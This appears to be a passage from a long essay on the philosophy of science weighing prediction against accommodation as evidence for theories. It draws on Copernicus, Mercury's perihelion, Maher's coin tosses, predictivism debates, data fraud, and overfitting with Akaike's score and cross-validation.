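The backward drift of Mars shows the difference between choosing a number to fit an observation and deriving the observation from a theory. Ptolemy's followers chose the size and speed of Mars's epicycle (extra circle) to reproduce the drift, so the drift supported this arrangement only for people who already believed the Earth was at the centre.

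Copernicus's theory gives the timing of the drift as well, since it happens whenever the Earth overtakes Mars. If a planet takes P years to go round the Sun, the Earth overtakes it every S years, where

1/S = 1 − 1/P

Mars takes 1.88 years on average to go once round the sky, which in Copernicus's system is the time it takes to go round the Sun. The formula then implies that Earth overtakes Mars every 2.14 years, which matches how often astronomers see Mars drift backwards. It also gives the correct interval for Jupiter, 1.09 years, from a period of 11.86 years. Ptolemy's system can match these intervals, but only because the speeds of its epicycles are chosen to fit them.

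The derivation is not quite free of assumptions, because the core of Copernicus's theory does not rule out extra motions that would hide the backward drift. Worrall imagines Mars on an epicycle, moving on it only when the Earth passes and in just the way needed to cancel the drift. Such a motion is absurd, so the possibility hardly weakens the argument. However, Copernicus had to adjust small epicycles to fit the sizes and exact timings of the drifts, as Ptolemy did.

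Vincenzo Crupi, in a chapter of *Proofs and Research Programmes* (Frigg, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), tries to do without naturalness. In his test, a fact strongly supports a theory if it follows from the theory together with other observations, but not from the theory alone, and if the fact and those observations are logically independent. He finds nine facts about the planets that pass this test for the core of Copernicus's theory and fail it for the core of Ptolemy's. For example, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn always drift backwards when they are opposite the Sun in the sky, and Mars has the longest backward drift and Saturn the shortest. The test also avoids Votsis's conflicting verdicts, because when each of two facts follows from the theory together with the other, both support the theory.

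The historian Neil Thomason argued in 1992 that the drifts could not strongly support Copernicus's theory, because Copernicus had set out to explain them. Crupi considers this irrelevant, because his test does not depend on what a theorist was trying to do.

Tycho Brahe's system, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth, raises a more serious difficulty. Crupi treats it as a variant of Ptolemy's, because the planets follow the same paths relative to the Earth in both. But Tycho's system also has the same relative motions as Copernicus's. If "the planets circle the Sun" is part of Tycho's core, the backward drifts seem to follow from it as easily as from Copernicus's. The facts therefore favour putting the Sun at the centre of the planets' orbits, but it is much less clear that they favour a moving Earth.

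### When a rescue is ad hoc

Scientists call a change to a theory's auxiliary assumptions ad hoc if they think it only saves the theory from an awkward result. Popper called a hypothesis ad hoc if it was introduced to explain a particular difficulty and could not be tested in any other way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Zahar distinguished three faults such a change can have: it may lead to no new predictions, lead to new predictions but have none confirmed, or not fit the spirit of the research programme.

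The Lorentz contraction is the usual example. If light is a wave in the ether, the Earth's motion through the ether at about 30 kilometres per second should affect how long light takes to travel in different directions. In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley sent light along two arms at right angles and found no such effect. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz separately proposed that objects moving through the ether shrink along their direction of motion by a factor of √(1 − v²/c²), where v is their speed and c the speed of light. At 30 kilometres per second, a one-metre arm would shrink by five millionths of a millimetre, just enough to cancel the expected effect.

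According to Worrall, the 1887 result supports the contraction for people who already believe in the ether, but gives nobody else a reason to believe in it. Popper's definition does not quite fit, because the contraction led to a new, testable prediction. If contraction alone were at work, changes in the Earth's speed through the ether would still affect an interferometer with arms of unequal length. In 1932, Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike looked for this effect and did not find it.

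Einstein had criticised the contraction as ad hoc long before this test. Leplin suggests that such criticism is really aimed at the theory being rescued, because the added hypothesis hides deep problems that call for a new theory. Marc Lange suggests that Lorentz had joined two unrelated claims, the contraction and the rest of his electrodynamics, since evidence for one did not support the other. Special relativity, by contrast, derives the same contraction factor from general principles about light and motion.

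A rescue can also turn out to be right. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's laws and worked out where an unseen planet would have to be to cause the error. The errors in Uranus's orbit gave only conditional support to a solar system with an extra planet, but astronomers could look for the planet, and the discovery of Neptune in 1846 supported Newton's theory itself. Wolfgang Pauli's neutrino, an unseen particle he proposed in 1930 to account for missing energy in radioactive decay, also looked ad hoc until physicists detected it in 1956. A judgement that a rescue is ad hoc may therefore be correct on the evidence at the time and still need revising later.

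### Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds

Mercury's perihelion, the point where the planet comes closest to the Sun, advances by 5,599 arcseconds per century as seen from the Earth (Jefferys and Berger, 1992, *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*). An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. The precession of the equinoxes accounts for 5,025 of these arcseconds and the pull of the other planets for 531. Newton's theory does not explain the remaining 43.

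In general relativity, the perihelion of a planet advances on each orbit by an extra angle, in radians, of

Δφ = 6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

Here G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the Sun, c the speed of light, a half the length of the orbit's long axis, and e the eccentricity, which measures how far the orbit is from a circle. For the Sun, GM/c² is 1.477 kilometres. Mercury's a is 57.91 million kilometres and its e is 0.2056, so

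Δφ = (6π × 1.477) / (57,910,000 × 0.9577) = 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians

This is 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, or 43.0 arcseconds over the 415.2 orbits Mercury completes in a century. Every number in the calculation comes from other measurements, which leaves no free parameter to fit to the unexplained advance.

Each Newtonian repair had something astronomers could adjust to fit the observed advance. Le Verrier and others proposed an undiscovered planet, Vulcan, whose mass and orbit they could choose. Other astronomers proposed rings of matter near the Sun, or a slightly flattened Sun. In 1895, Simon Newcomb suggested that the power of distance in the law of gravity might differ slightly from 2. A power of about 2.00000016 gives the observed advance, but if the advance had been 80 arcseconds, he could have chosen 2.0000003 instead. Other evidence could have supported these repairs, as the discovery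 of Neptune supported Newton's theory. But according to Jefferys and Berger, nobody confirmed the sightings of Vulcan, the matter rings seemed increasingly unlikely, and existing evidence ruled out an arbitrary change to the law of gravity.

Votsis notes that two of Einstein's letters, to Arnold Sommerfeld and Hendrik Lorentz, suggest that he considered Mercury's orbit when choosing between versions of his theory. An earlier version, which he tested with his friend Michele Besso in 1913, gave only about 18 arcseconds. But choosing among a few versions leaves much less room to fit the data than choosing a number freely, and the earlier version's failure shows that a theory of this kind could get Mercury's orbit wrong.

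Jefferys and Berger calculate how strongly Mercury's orbit supports Einstein's theory over a Newtonian theory with an adjustable quantity. They use figures published in 1921 by Charles Lane Poor, an astronomer who opposed relativity. Poor gave the unexplained advance as 41.6 arcseconds and Einstein's prediction as 42.9. Jefferys and Berger convert Poor's error for the advance to a standard deviation of 2.0. If Einstein is right, measurements should cluster around 42.9, and the probability density at 41.6 is 0.16 per arcsecond.

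The adjustable theory makes no definite prediction, so they have to assign probabilities to the advances it might produce. They centre a bell curve on zero, because Newton's theory had worked so well that small departures from it were more believable than large ones, and set its standard deviation at 50 arcseconds, because a much larger effect would also have noticeably disturbed Venus, the Earth and Mars. Most of the probability then falls on values that astronomers did not observe, and the density at 41.6 arcseconds is only 0.0056.

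The measurement multiplies the odds on Einstein's theory by the Bayes factor, which is 0.16 divided by 0.0056, or 28.6 (from the unrounded figures). Someone who had given Einstein's theory a probability of 5 per cent and the adjustable theory 95 per cent would now give Einstein's about 60 per cent. The adjustable theory becomes less probable, even though it can fit the measurement perfectly, because it could also have fitted many other results.

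The width of 50 arcseconds is a rough guess, but changing it makes little difference. The factor is at least 27.76 for a bell curve of any width centred on zero, and at least 15 for any distribution that is symmetrical about zero and declines on both sides. With a factor of 15, the same sceptic would end up at about 44 per cent.

The assumption that the perihelion is as likely to shift backward as forward matters more. A planet inside Mercury's orbit or a flattened Sun would normally push it forward. Leaving out the negative half of the bell curve doubles the density at 41.6 and cuts the factor from 28.6 to about 14. Putting all the Newtonian probability on exactly 41.6 would lower the factor to 0.8, which slightly favours the repair.

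Jefferys and Berger exclude that last choice by requiring a distribution that would have been reasonable before anyone saw the data. This requirement is hard to apply to Mercury's orbit, because astronomers had known about the discrepancy since the 1840s. If they were already certain of it in 1915, its probability was 1, and Bayes' rule then leaves the probability of Einstein's theory unchanged. Howson proposes using the probabilities people would have assigned if they had known everything except the discrepancy. Worrall doubts that anyone can say exactly what those probabilities would have been. The lower limit of 15 reduces this problem because it requires agreement only on the general shape of the distribution.

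## What a correct prediction shows about the method behind a theory

The Bayes factor for Mercury's orbit depends on two theories and a measurement, not on who proposed the theories. In *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, Maher (1988) argues that how a theory came about can matter too, because a correct prediction is evidence that the theorist has a reliable method, and a theory from a reliable method is more likely to be true. "Method" here means any way of arriving at a hypothesis, from a long calculation to a hunch.

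### Ninety-nine coin tosses

Maher imagines someone who watches 99 tosses of an ordinary-looking coin and records the results, which show no pattern. When an experimenter asks for the first 100 results, this person reads back the 99 and guesses heads for the hundredth. A second person must predict all 100 results before the tossing starts. The first 99 predictions turn out to be correct, and the prediction for the hundredth is also heads.

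The reciter and the caller gave the same outcomes for all 100 tosses, and both were right about the first 99. But the people Maher talked to gave the reciter's guess about the 100th toss a probability of about one half and the caller's a probability near one.

Bayes' rule supports the inference that someone who correctly calls 99 coin tosses has a reliable method, even if such a method seemed almost impossible at the start. Suppose the probability that a stranger can reliably call coin tosses is one in a trillion, or 10⁻¹², and that anyone who can't is guessing. A guesser gets 99 tosses right with probability (1/2)⁹⁹, or about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰. The caller's success is therefore about 6 × 10¹⁷ times more likely to have come from a reliable method than from luck.

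Let r be the probability that a person's method is reliable, and s the probability that the next call is right if it isn't. Then

P(next call is right) = r + (1 − r)s

For the caller, r is now so close to 1 that the next call is almost certain to be right. For the reciter, r is still one in a trillion, because anyone can read back a list. With s at one half, the reciter's next guess is no better than chance.

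A shorter run of correct calls would be much less convincing. After 20 correct calls, the probability that the caller's method is reliable would be only about one in a million. It would pass one half at the fortieth call and 99.9 per cent by the fiftieth.

The reasoning in the coin-toss case carries over to science, though the numbers are less extreme. Schindler, in *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*, doubts that the case has much to do with science, because coin tosses, unlike the phenomena that theories predict, are inherently unpredictable. Suppose a colleague thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a theorist's method leads to true theories, and that a theory from a bad method would get a certain result right one time in ten. If the theorist predicts the result correctly, the probability that the method is good rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1), or 81 per cent. If the theorist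 built the theory around the result, the theory was bound to fit whether or not the method was good, so the probability stays at 30 per cent.

The scientist who secretly altered her theory and then announced a prediction was therefore lying about her judgement, which she credited with a success it had never had. Douglas and Magnus quote Gardner, who thought such a lie comparable to fabricating experimental results.

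According to Maher, prediction loses this advantage if we already know that the method is reliable or that it is pure guesswork. The advantage can even reverse in odd cases. Suppose the experimenter tossed the coin in advance and asks people to recite the first 99 results only if the hundredth was heads. A reciter who guesses heads for the hundredth toss is then certain to be right. Maher's proof rules out such cases by assumption, and he argues that scientists rarely meet them.

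### A sequence that alternates

In 2001, Marc Lange changed one detail of the example by making the 99 tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails, ending with heads. Both the reciter and the caller say that the hundredth toss will be tails. Most people would now trust the reciter about as much as the caller.

This is because the tosses are now evidence of a pattern. If the probability that someone had rigged the coin to alternate was one in a trillion before the tosses, applying the earlier calculation to the coin instead of the caller makes rigging far more likely than chance. Anyone who has seen the results can therefore expect tails next.

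The formula above comes from Maher's own proof, and it gives the right answer in this case. When the tosses alternate, s is close to 1 even for someone with no special method, so the size of r hardly matters. Choi, in *Preregistration and Predictivism*, disagrees and follows Lange in holding that Maher's account gets this case wrong.

The formula doesn't explain why s is high for one sequence and not for the other. Lange addresses this with Nelson Goodman's idea of an arbitrary conjunction, a statement whose parts are so unrelated that evidence for one is no evidence for the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that joins statements about the Sun's helium, the weekday of a date in 2017 and 17 being prime. A patternless list of tosses looks like an arbitrary conjunction, so the first 99 results are no evidence about the hundredth. But when someone correctly predicts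 all 99, we begin to suspect that something we haven't noticed connects the tosses.

Lange infers that the difference between prediction and accommodation is a side effect of how coherent theories are. Scientists who add parts to a theory to fit awkward results tend to produce arbitrary combinations of claims, as he thinks Lorentz did with length contraction, while theories that make successful predictions are usually coherent. For Lange, if we can see that a theory is coherent, it makes no difference that its author knew the data.

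### Good aim, fudging and background beliefs

Roger White's 2003 defence of prediction starts from the question of why the theorist chose a theory that implies the data. Some earlier defences claimed that only the truth of a theory could explain why it fits data that nobody built it to fit. That is a mistake, because what a theory implies is a matter of logic, and nothing causes it to imply one result and not another.

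A theory may fit the data because the theorist designed it to. Or the theorist may, like a good archer, have good aim, meaning a way of choosing theories that tends to lead to true ones. The fit is evidence of good aim if we can rule out design, but White says it is no evidence about aim if the theorist designed the theory to fit. That seems too strong for many real theories. Reading back 99 tosses takes no skill, but fitting a hundred varied measurements with one simple law is hard and shows some ability.

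Peter Lipton worried that a theorist who already knows the data, and therefore the answer the theory has to give, "does whatever it takes to get it", in a passage that Schindler quotes. The resulting theory may fit the data but be strained. A theorist who doesn't know the result isn't tempted to force the theory to fit it. Overfitting, in which a curve follows the errors in the data, is a related danger.

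Lipton argues that scientists are imperfect judges of whether a theory is strained, particularly when it is their own, so knowing that someone accommodated the data is a useful warning. Schindler argues that this gives scientists a reason to prefer facts that were unknown when the theory appeared. Nobody can have adjusted the theory to fit those facts, whereas outsiders often cannot tell whether it was adjusted to fit known ones.

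Barnes holds that a successful prediction supports the predictor's background beliefs as well as the theory. For example, if a physicist uses Newton's laws to correctly predict the pendulum's period at 90 degrees, her success also supports her reliance on those laws, which she uses for springs and planets too. The defender of the patched rule chose the size of the correction from the measurement alone, so the fit doesn't support any broader belief.

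According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnes thinks that accommodators, who rely on an observed result when they endorse a theory, sometimes do so under social pressure and give the theory more credit than their evidence warrants. He also argues that prediction has an advantage even when everyone is honest and careful. He compares an honest, careful accommodator with an equally honest, careful predictor, who endorsed the theory without observing the result, and makes them as alike as he can in other ways. He shows that a third person who trusts other scientists' judgement should be more confident in the theory after hearing from the predictor.

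### Weak and strong predictivism

Keynes objected that people who make predictions usually have other grounds for their hypotheses, and Howson developed this objection into an argument about prior probabilities. He compares a theory that implies a result outright with one that has a free parameter, which its supporters set using the result.

Suppose two theories each start with a probability of 0.2. The first predicts the result, and the second has a parameter with ten equally probable values, only one of which gives the result. The second theory with that value filled in therefore starts with a probability of only 0.02. If the overall probability of the result was 0.4, observing it multiplies both probabilities by 2.5, raising the first theory to 0.5 and the second with that value to 0.05. The first theory ends up more probable than this version of the second because it was already more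 probable before the result was observed.

Howson's argument works well for theories whose contents we can read, but it does not explain the coin case. The reciter and the caller assert the same sequence, so its prior probability is the same for both, but we learn different things about them. Keynes could say that the caller must have had good grounds for the list, and Maher would agree, but the 99 correct calls are our only evidence of those grounds.

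Many philosophers now distinguish two versions of predictivism. Strong predictivism holds that predicting a result intrinsically supports a theory more than accommodating it does. Weak predictivism holds that a successful prediction is a sign of something else in the theory's favour, such as a reliable method or the absence of fudging.

Strong predictivism has few defenders. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, objects that it gives a mysterious importance to how a hypothesis originated. Standard theories of justification are based on things like perception and coherence, not on how someone thought of a claim.

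White calls his predictivism strong. He argues that even scientists who know all the relevant evidence cannot be sure how reliable their instruments and ways of weighing evidence are, so they can still learn something from a correct prediction. Dellsén counts White as a weak predictivist, which seems right, because in White's argument the prediction matters only as a sign that the method behind the theory is reliable.

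Critics of predictivism often accept the weak version. Robin Collins argued in 1994 that prediction has no special value, but granted that knowing a theory predicted its data can tell us something about the theory's structure. David Harker wrote in 2008 that we should leave predictivism behind, but allowed that some weak versions may be correct. He feared that the label would lead people to rank predictive success above other good signs, such as endorsement by reliable scientists. Worrall, in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2014), says that Maher has found no scientifically significant way in which the order of theory and evidence matters.

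The remaining dispute is about how much a correct prediction adds for someone who can examine the method directly. If the caller showed us a magnet under the table and explained how it controlled the coin, we would trust the next call because of the magnet, and the 99 successes would add little. A physicist who can see that general relativity has no free parameter to fit to Mercury's orbit is in a similar position. But colleagues can't check every choice that went into a complicated theory, so a successful prediction may be their best available evidence that its author chose well.

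### Data adjusted to fit the theory

A theorist who already knows the data can adjust the theory to fit them. Dellsén argues that such accommodation also has an advantage over prediction, because accommodated data are less likely to be fraudulent. Scientists who have already made a prediction have a motive to adjust the data, but those who collect data before they have a hypothesis cannot be trying to make the data fit it.

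Dellsén's examples include honest self-deception. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced N-rays, a new kind of radiation that supposedly made electric sparks slightly brighter. More than 40 French scientists said they had seen the effect, but N-rays do not exist. Another example is Gregor Mendel's data. His laws of inheritance predicted three yellow peas for every green one in a second generation, and he reported 3.01 to 1. The statistician Ronald Fisher concluded in 1936 that someone had falsified the data from most of Mendel's experiments, and suspected an assistant. Dellsén also cites a 2009 analysis of surveys in which 2 per cent of scientists admitted to fabricating, falsifying or modifying data and 14 per cent said they knew of colleagues who had.

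To show how doubts about data affect a hypothesis, Dellsén uses a rule by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey for evidence that is itself uncertain:

new P(H) = P(H|D) × new P(D) + P(H|not D) × new P(not D)

Suppose a hypothesis has a probability of 0.7 if the data are accurate and 0.2 if they are not. Its overall probability is then 0.69 if we are 98 per cent sure that accommodated data are accurate, but 0.65 if we are only 90 per cent sure that predicted data are accurate.

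Dellsén does not think this refutes weak predictivism. He believes that in most cases prediction and accommodation each have some advantage, and that there is no obvious way to tell which advantage is greater. His argument also has little force for people who collected the data themselves, or when a theory's opponents test it.

Choi replies that preregistration can remove the advantage. Preregistering a study means publicly recording its hypothesis and the plans for collecting and analysing data before it begins, which makes it harder to leave out awkward measurements later. Choi adds that accommodators have motives too, since they may want their data to lead to a simple or surprising hypothesis that a journal will publish. The reply is more convincing for selective reporting than for invented data, because a plan posted in advance does not stop anyone from making up measurements. Choi accepts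 that the protection against fraud comes from publishing the raw data, which journals often require along with preregistration.

### Counting the failures

Syrjänen rejects predictivism based on novelty altogether. He agrees that accommodation has real dangers, but he thinks prediction has its own, and that accommodating more data can often outweigh whatever advantage prediction has. He also asks whether we should have less confidence in general relativity if Einstein had known that the Sun bends starlight and had used that fact to build the theory. He finds it hard to believe that our best knowledge could depend on such an accident.

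Syrjänen's main argument against treating a successful prediction as a sign of truth is that selection could explain the success. Bas van Fraassen argued in 1980 that scientific theories are successful because they face fierce competition and only the successful ones survive. Syrjänen applies this to novel predictions, arguing that many theorists have made many attempts over a long time, so some would succeed even if their theories were false.

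The strength of Syrjänen's argument depends on how unlikely a success was and how many people tried. If a million people each guess 20 coin tosses, about one of them can be expected to get all 20 right, so one perfect run is no sign that anyone has a method. But no crowd could explain 99 correct calls, because even if eight billion people had each guessed a fresh set of 99 tosses every second since the Big Bang, the chance of a single perfect set would be under 1 per cent. For most famous predictions, nobody knows how many people tried, and the probability of success is usually a rough guess.

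Syrjänen proposes judging a theory by how well it predicts, regardless of what its author knew. His measures include how specific its predictions are and how wide a range of results they cover. Historical accidents then don't affect the judgment, but neither does the track record of the person or group behind the theory, which was the only evidence we had in the caller's case.

Estimating a track record requires knowing the failures as well as the successes. Choi suggests that public registers of planned studies could help, because they record predictions before anyone knows the results. Published papers are a poor substitute, since Choi cites an estimate that close to half of the studies preregistered on one large site remain unpublished, about a quarter of them because the researchers found no clear positive result.

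### How people judge the two cases

Maher's evidence about people's intuitions came from conversations. Strittmatter, Dewitt and Lagnado (2023), in *Do people prefer prediction over accommodation?*, ran an online experiment with 101 people, using doctors instead of coins. Participants read about a patient who describes his symptoms to two doctors. One diagnoses a made-up disease, Ebrosis, and correctly predicts that tests 2, 7 and 11 in a routine set of 20 will be positive. The other diagnoses a different made-up disease, Morinus, after seeing the same results. Someone who knew only that three tests would be positive would have a 1 in 1,140 chance of guessing which three.

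Participants rated the probability of each diagnosis and the reliability of each doctor from 0 to 100. Half read about the predicting doctor first and half read about the other doctor first, but the order made no detectable difference. On average, they rated the predicting doctor as more reliable, and a difference that large would arise by chance only about 0.3 per cent of the time. They also rated the predicted diagnosis as more probable, but the evidence was weaker, since such a difference would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time on one standard test and about 2 per cent on another.

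When participants explained their probability ratings, 29 favoured the doctor who made the prediction, 13 favoured the other doctor and 59 had no preference. Many of the 29 thought the correct prediction showed expertise, which is close to Maher's argument. Some of the 13 suspected the predicting doctor of looking for confirmation, although neither doctor in the story had any control over the tests.

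This preference is much weaker than the one Maher reported, perhaps because the story differs from his in two ways. The predicting doctor succeeds only once, and the two doctors reach different diagnoses, whereas Maher's reciter and caller agree. Strittmatter and colleagues also note that the prediction may have made the test results seem more meaningful in general, which would have helped the second doctor too. They suggest showing each doctor to a separate group and testing a case where both doctors reach the same diagnosis.

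Schindler asked researchers directly whether known phenomena that a theory explains or new phenomena that it correctly predicts are better evidence for it, or whether the two count the same.

| Group | New phenomena predicted | Count the same | Known phenomena explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 214 natural scientists | 54.7% | 33.6% | 11.7% |
| 86 philosophers of science | 54.7% | 32.6% | 12.8% |
| 278 social scientists | 36.4% | 42.5% | 21.1% |

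Schindler suggests that the social scientists may have answered as they did because they undervalue prediction, or because they have learned that reliable predictions are rare in a field where many causes interact. The people who chose to take part may have been unusually interested in such questions. The survey left open whether anyone had adjusted the theory to fit the known phenomena, so those who preferred predictions may have been expressing Lipton's worry about fudging rather than a belief in strong predictivism.

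## Overfitting and the error of extrapolated curves

Overfitting is the statistical counterpart of Lipton's worry about fudging. An overfitted curve follows the errors in its data and so makes measurably worse predictions. Some philosophers think overfitting explains why a successful prediction can deserve more credit than a good fit. But the usual safeguards against it are meant for new data of the same kind as the old, and a curve can pass them and still fail outside the range of the old data.

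### A line and a polynomial through six readings

A spring stretches 2 centimetres for every 100 grams hung from it. Someone hangs six loads from it, from 100 to 600 grams, and measures the stretch with a ruler as 2.1, 3.8, 6.2, 7.9, 10.1 and 11.8 centimetres. Each reading is 1 or 2 millimetres out. The best straight line misses the readings by about 1.5 millimetres on average. A fifth-degree polynomial, which adds a constant to multiples of the load and its powers up to the fifth, has six adjustable coefficients, enough to pass exactly through all six readings.

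| Load | True stretch (cm) | Line (cm) | Polynomial (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 g | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 350 g | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| 550 g | 11.0 | 10.9 | 11.3 |
| 700 g | 14.0 | 13.9 | 5.0 |
| 800 g | 16.0 | 15.9 | −30.1 |

Between the readings the polynomial is off by half a centimetre at worst in this table. At 800 grams it implies that the load makes the spring 30 centimetres shorter. The arithmetic behind the 700-gram value shows where the trouble comes from:

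6 × 11.8 − 15 × 10.1 + 20 × 7.9 − 15 × 6.2 + 6 × 3.8 − 2.1 = 5.0

With perfect readings, this sum would give 14 centimetres. But it multiplies the error in the 400-gram reading by 20 and the errors in the two neighbouring readings by 15, so the six small errors together change the result by 9 centimetres.

### Akaike's score

Nobody would draw that polynomial through six ruler readings, but it is often hard to judge by eye how complicated a curve the data justify. In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike proposed a score for comparing models, where a "model" is a whole family of curves, such as all straight lines:

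score = log-likelihood − k

The log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of the probability of the data under the best-fitting curve in the family, and k is the number of adjustable parameters. A higher score is better.

The penalty corrects for the best-fitting curve's fit to the errors in this particular data set. Under Akaike's assumptions, fitting those errors raises the log-likelihood by about half a unit per parameter on the original data and lowers it by about half a unit per parameter on a second data set with different errors. The log-likelihood on the original data therefore overstates how well the curve will fit new data by about one unit per parameter.

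Suppose a model with 2 parameters has a log-likelihood of −20 and a model with 7 parameters has −17. Subtracting the number of parameters from each log-likelihood gives scores of −22 and −24, so the simpler model scores higher. The data are about 20 times (e³) more probable under the complicated model's best curve, but they would have to be about 148 times (e⁵) more probable to offset its five extra parameters.

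Akaike proved that, under certain conditions, his score correctly estimates, on average, how accurately a fitted model will predict new data. This makes simplicity useful even if the world is not simple. The entry on Ockham's razor in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts Akaike's approach with a 1921 proposal by Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys to give simpler equations higher prior probabilities. Popper objected that simpler theories are often less probable. A straight line is a parabola with no curvature, so "the relation is a straight line" cannot be more probable than "the relation is a parabola, possibly with no curvature". Akaike's score avoids this objection because it estimates predictive accuracy rather than the probability that a model is true.

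### Penny and Annie

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, apply this to two imaginary scientists with the same data. Penny Predictor bases her theory on the first part of the data and then accurately predicts the rest. Annie Accommodator sees all the data before proposing hers. Hitchcock and Sober ask whose theory will do better on future data.

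If both scientists propose the same theory, it will do equally well whoever thought of it. If they propose different theories and we can calculate Akaike's score for each, the scores already allow for overfitting, so who predicted what doesn't matter. But when we don't know what the theories are, or how the scientists arrived at them, Penny's success is informative.

Suppose the loads on the spring go up to 800 grams, and we know only that both theories match all eight readings to within 2 millimetres. Annie's theory might be a straight line or an eight-coefficient polynomial, which can match any eight readings. Penny based hers on only the first six readings. A six-coefficient polynomial through those six would have missed the 700-gram reading by about 9 centimetres, so we can rule it out without seeing her theory.

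Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it does nothing to guard against overfitting. Their example of harmless accommodation, which Douglas and Magnus quote, is similar to Mayo's class average. Marsha measures her desk at 150 centimetres and concludes that it is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hitchcock and Sober take no position on how often real science resembles each of their cases.

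Annie set her parameters from more data than Penny did, so if she guards against overfitting as carefully, her theory should on average predict slightly better. The argument favours Penny only if there is reason to suspect Annie's method.

Douglas and Magnus add that the argument covers the step from data to a pattern in the data, such as the width of a desk or the shape of a curve, but not the further step to a theory that explains the pattern. Hitchcock and Sober think their reasoning extends to theories too, with "the Sun is at the centre" as the model and the details of the orbits as its adjustable parameters.

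### Cross-validation and its limit

Forster (2006), in *A Philosopher's Guide to Empirical Success*, prefers a more direct check called leave-one-out cross-validation. The modeller removes one data point and fits the model to the others, so the removed point doesn't influence the curve used to predict it. The modeller then squares the prediction error for that point, repeats the process for every other point and averages the squared errors.

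On the spring readings, the straight line's typical error rises from 1.5 millimetres to 2.2 when it has to predict a reading left out of the fit. A fourth-degree polynomial fits slightly better than the line, with a typical error of 1.2 millimetres, but its typical error on omitted readings is 28 millimetres. The six-coefficient polynomial gives no definite prediction, because the five remaining readings cannot determine six coefficients. Akaike's theorem also does not cover a model with as many parameters as data points. Forster judges that such a model has no empirical success, however well it fits.

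The fourth-power polynomial makes its two largest errors, 48 millimetres each, when the missing reading is for the lightest or the heaviest load, because the curve then has to extrapolate by 100 grams. With thousands of readings spread over the same range, leaving one out would hardly change the curve, and the test would involve almost no extrapolation. Cross-validation that holds back a random tenth or half of that many readings would also involve almost no extrapolation, like the random split of pendulum timings.

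Forster shows what this misses by comparing Kepler's ellipses with Copernicus's circles. Adding an epicycle to a Copernican model can never make its best fit worse, since the new circle could have a radius of zero, and with enough circles the model can come arbitrarily close to a planet's true path. Kepler's ellipses are only approximately right. When observations are few, Akaike's penalty for the extra circles may well be large enough that Kepler's model scores better. As observations accumulate, a Copernican model with enough circles could score better than Kepler's, both on Akaike's criterion and in cross-validation.

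Kepler found that the cube of a planet's distance from the Sun, divided by the square of its period, is the same for every planet. Neither Akaike's score nor leave-one-out cross-validation reflects this, because both test an ellipse fitted to each planet separately. Forster suggests leaving out a whole planet. Jupiter is 5.20 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so Kepler's law gives it a period of 5.20^1.5, or 11.86 years, which is correct. A Copernican model has a separate radius and period for each planet, so it predicts nothing about an omitted planet.

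Forster distinguishes errors in estimating parameters, which come from limited and noisy data, from errors of extrapolation, which come from using a model in a different domain. More data of the same kind reduces estimation errors but may not reduce extrapolation errors. For example, the two pendulum rules would get nearly equal Akaike scores on small swings timed with a stopwatch, although only one is right at 90 degrees.

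Rabinowicz and Rosset (2020), in *Assessing prediction error at interpolation and extrapolation points*, point out that Akaike's score and its variants rest on in-sample error, the error on fresh measurements made at the same points as the old ones. This is the wrong quantity for judging predictions anywhere else, even between the old points. To adapt these scores, they propose two estimators that also apply at new points. Such estimators can allow for growing uncertainty away from the data, but only on the assumption that the model's general form still holds there, which is false for the constant pendulum rule.

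### Testing under new conditions

Models can instead be tested under conditions that were not used to fit them. In *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology*, Busemeyer and Wang (2000) set out a procedure for this, which they note researchers had long used informally. It divides the experimental conditions into two groups, unlike cross-validation, which divides the data at random. The researcher fits each model to the results from one group, checks that those results determine its parameters precisely, and then uses the same parameter values to predict the results from the other group. If the models' predictions differ enough to tell them apart, the researcher selects the model whose predictions are closest to the actual results.

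The psychologists Busemeyer and Wang tried the method on 29 computer-simulated choices between two gambles. They fitted three models to the 17 choices with small or medium payoffs and tested them on the 12 with large ones. In the simulation, as in a theory of decision-making that Busemeyer had helped develop, a choice depends on the difference in value between the gambles divided by how widely the outcomes vary. Only one of the three models included this variation, but it wrongly treated 100 dollars as exactly ten times as good as 10.

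Lower numbers in the table are better, and zero would match the model that generated the choices. The middle column is Akaike's score multiplied by −2, as is common in statistics. The last column measures misfit the same way but without a penalty for parameters.

| Model | Parameters | Akaike's criterion, small and medium payoffs | Misfit, large payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, ignores variation | 1 | 840.8 | 6,420 |
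| Flexible, ignores variation | 6 | 44.8 | 74,216 |
| Includes variation | 2 | 176.8 | 272 |

Akaike's criterion chose the flexible model, but that model's misfit on large payoffs was more than 270 times that of the model that included variation. It also did worse than the one-parameter model. This is probably because, in the formulas, the variation in outcomes grows faster than the difference in value when all the payoffs grow. The simulated choices therefore drift towards 50–50, whereas a model that ignores variation implies that people become almost certain of their choice.

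The paper's other simulation, of shoppers, has a similar outcome. A cubic curve fitted the purchases of products with low or medium appeal better than an S-shaped curve did. For more appealing products the cubic curve turned downward, which implausibly implies that shoppers buy less of a product as its appeal increases.

These simulations favoured the method because one candidate in each already had roughly the right form. Testing under new conditions can pick out such a model where Akaike's criterion does not, but real researchers may have no such candidate. The method also requires the parameters to keep the same values in both sets of conditions, and researchers have to decide which conditions to hold back. Busemeyer and Wang think a skilful choice usually tests the models better than a random one. They still recommend cross-validation for small samples, where errors in the parameters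 are the main danger.

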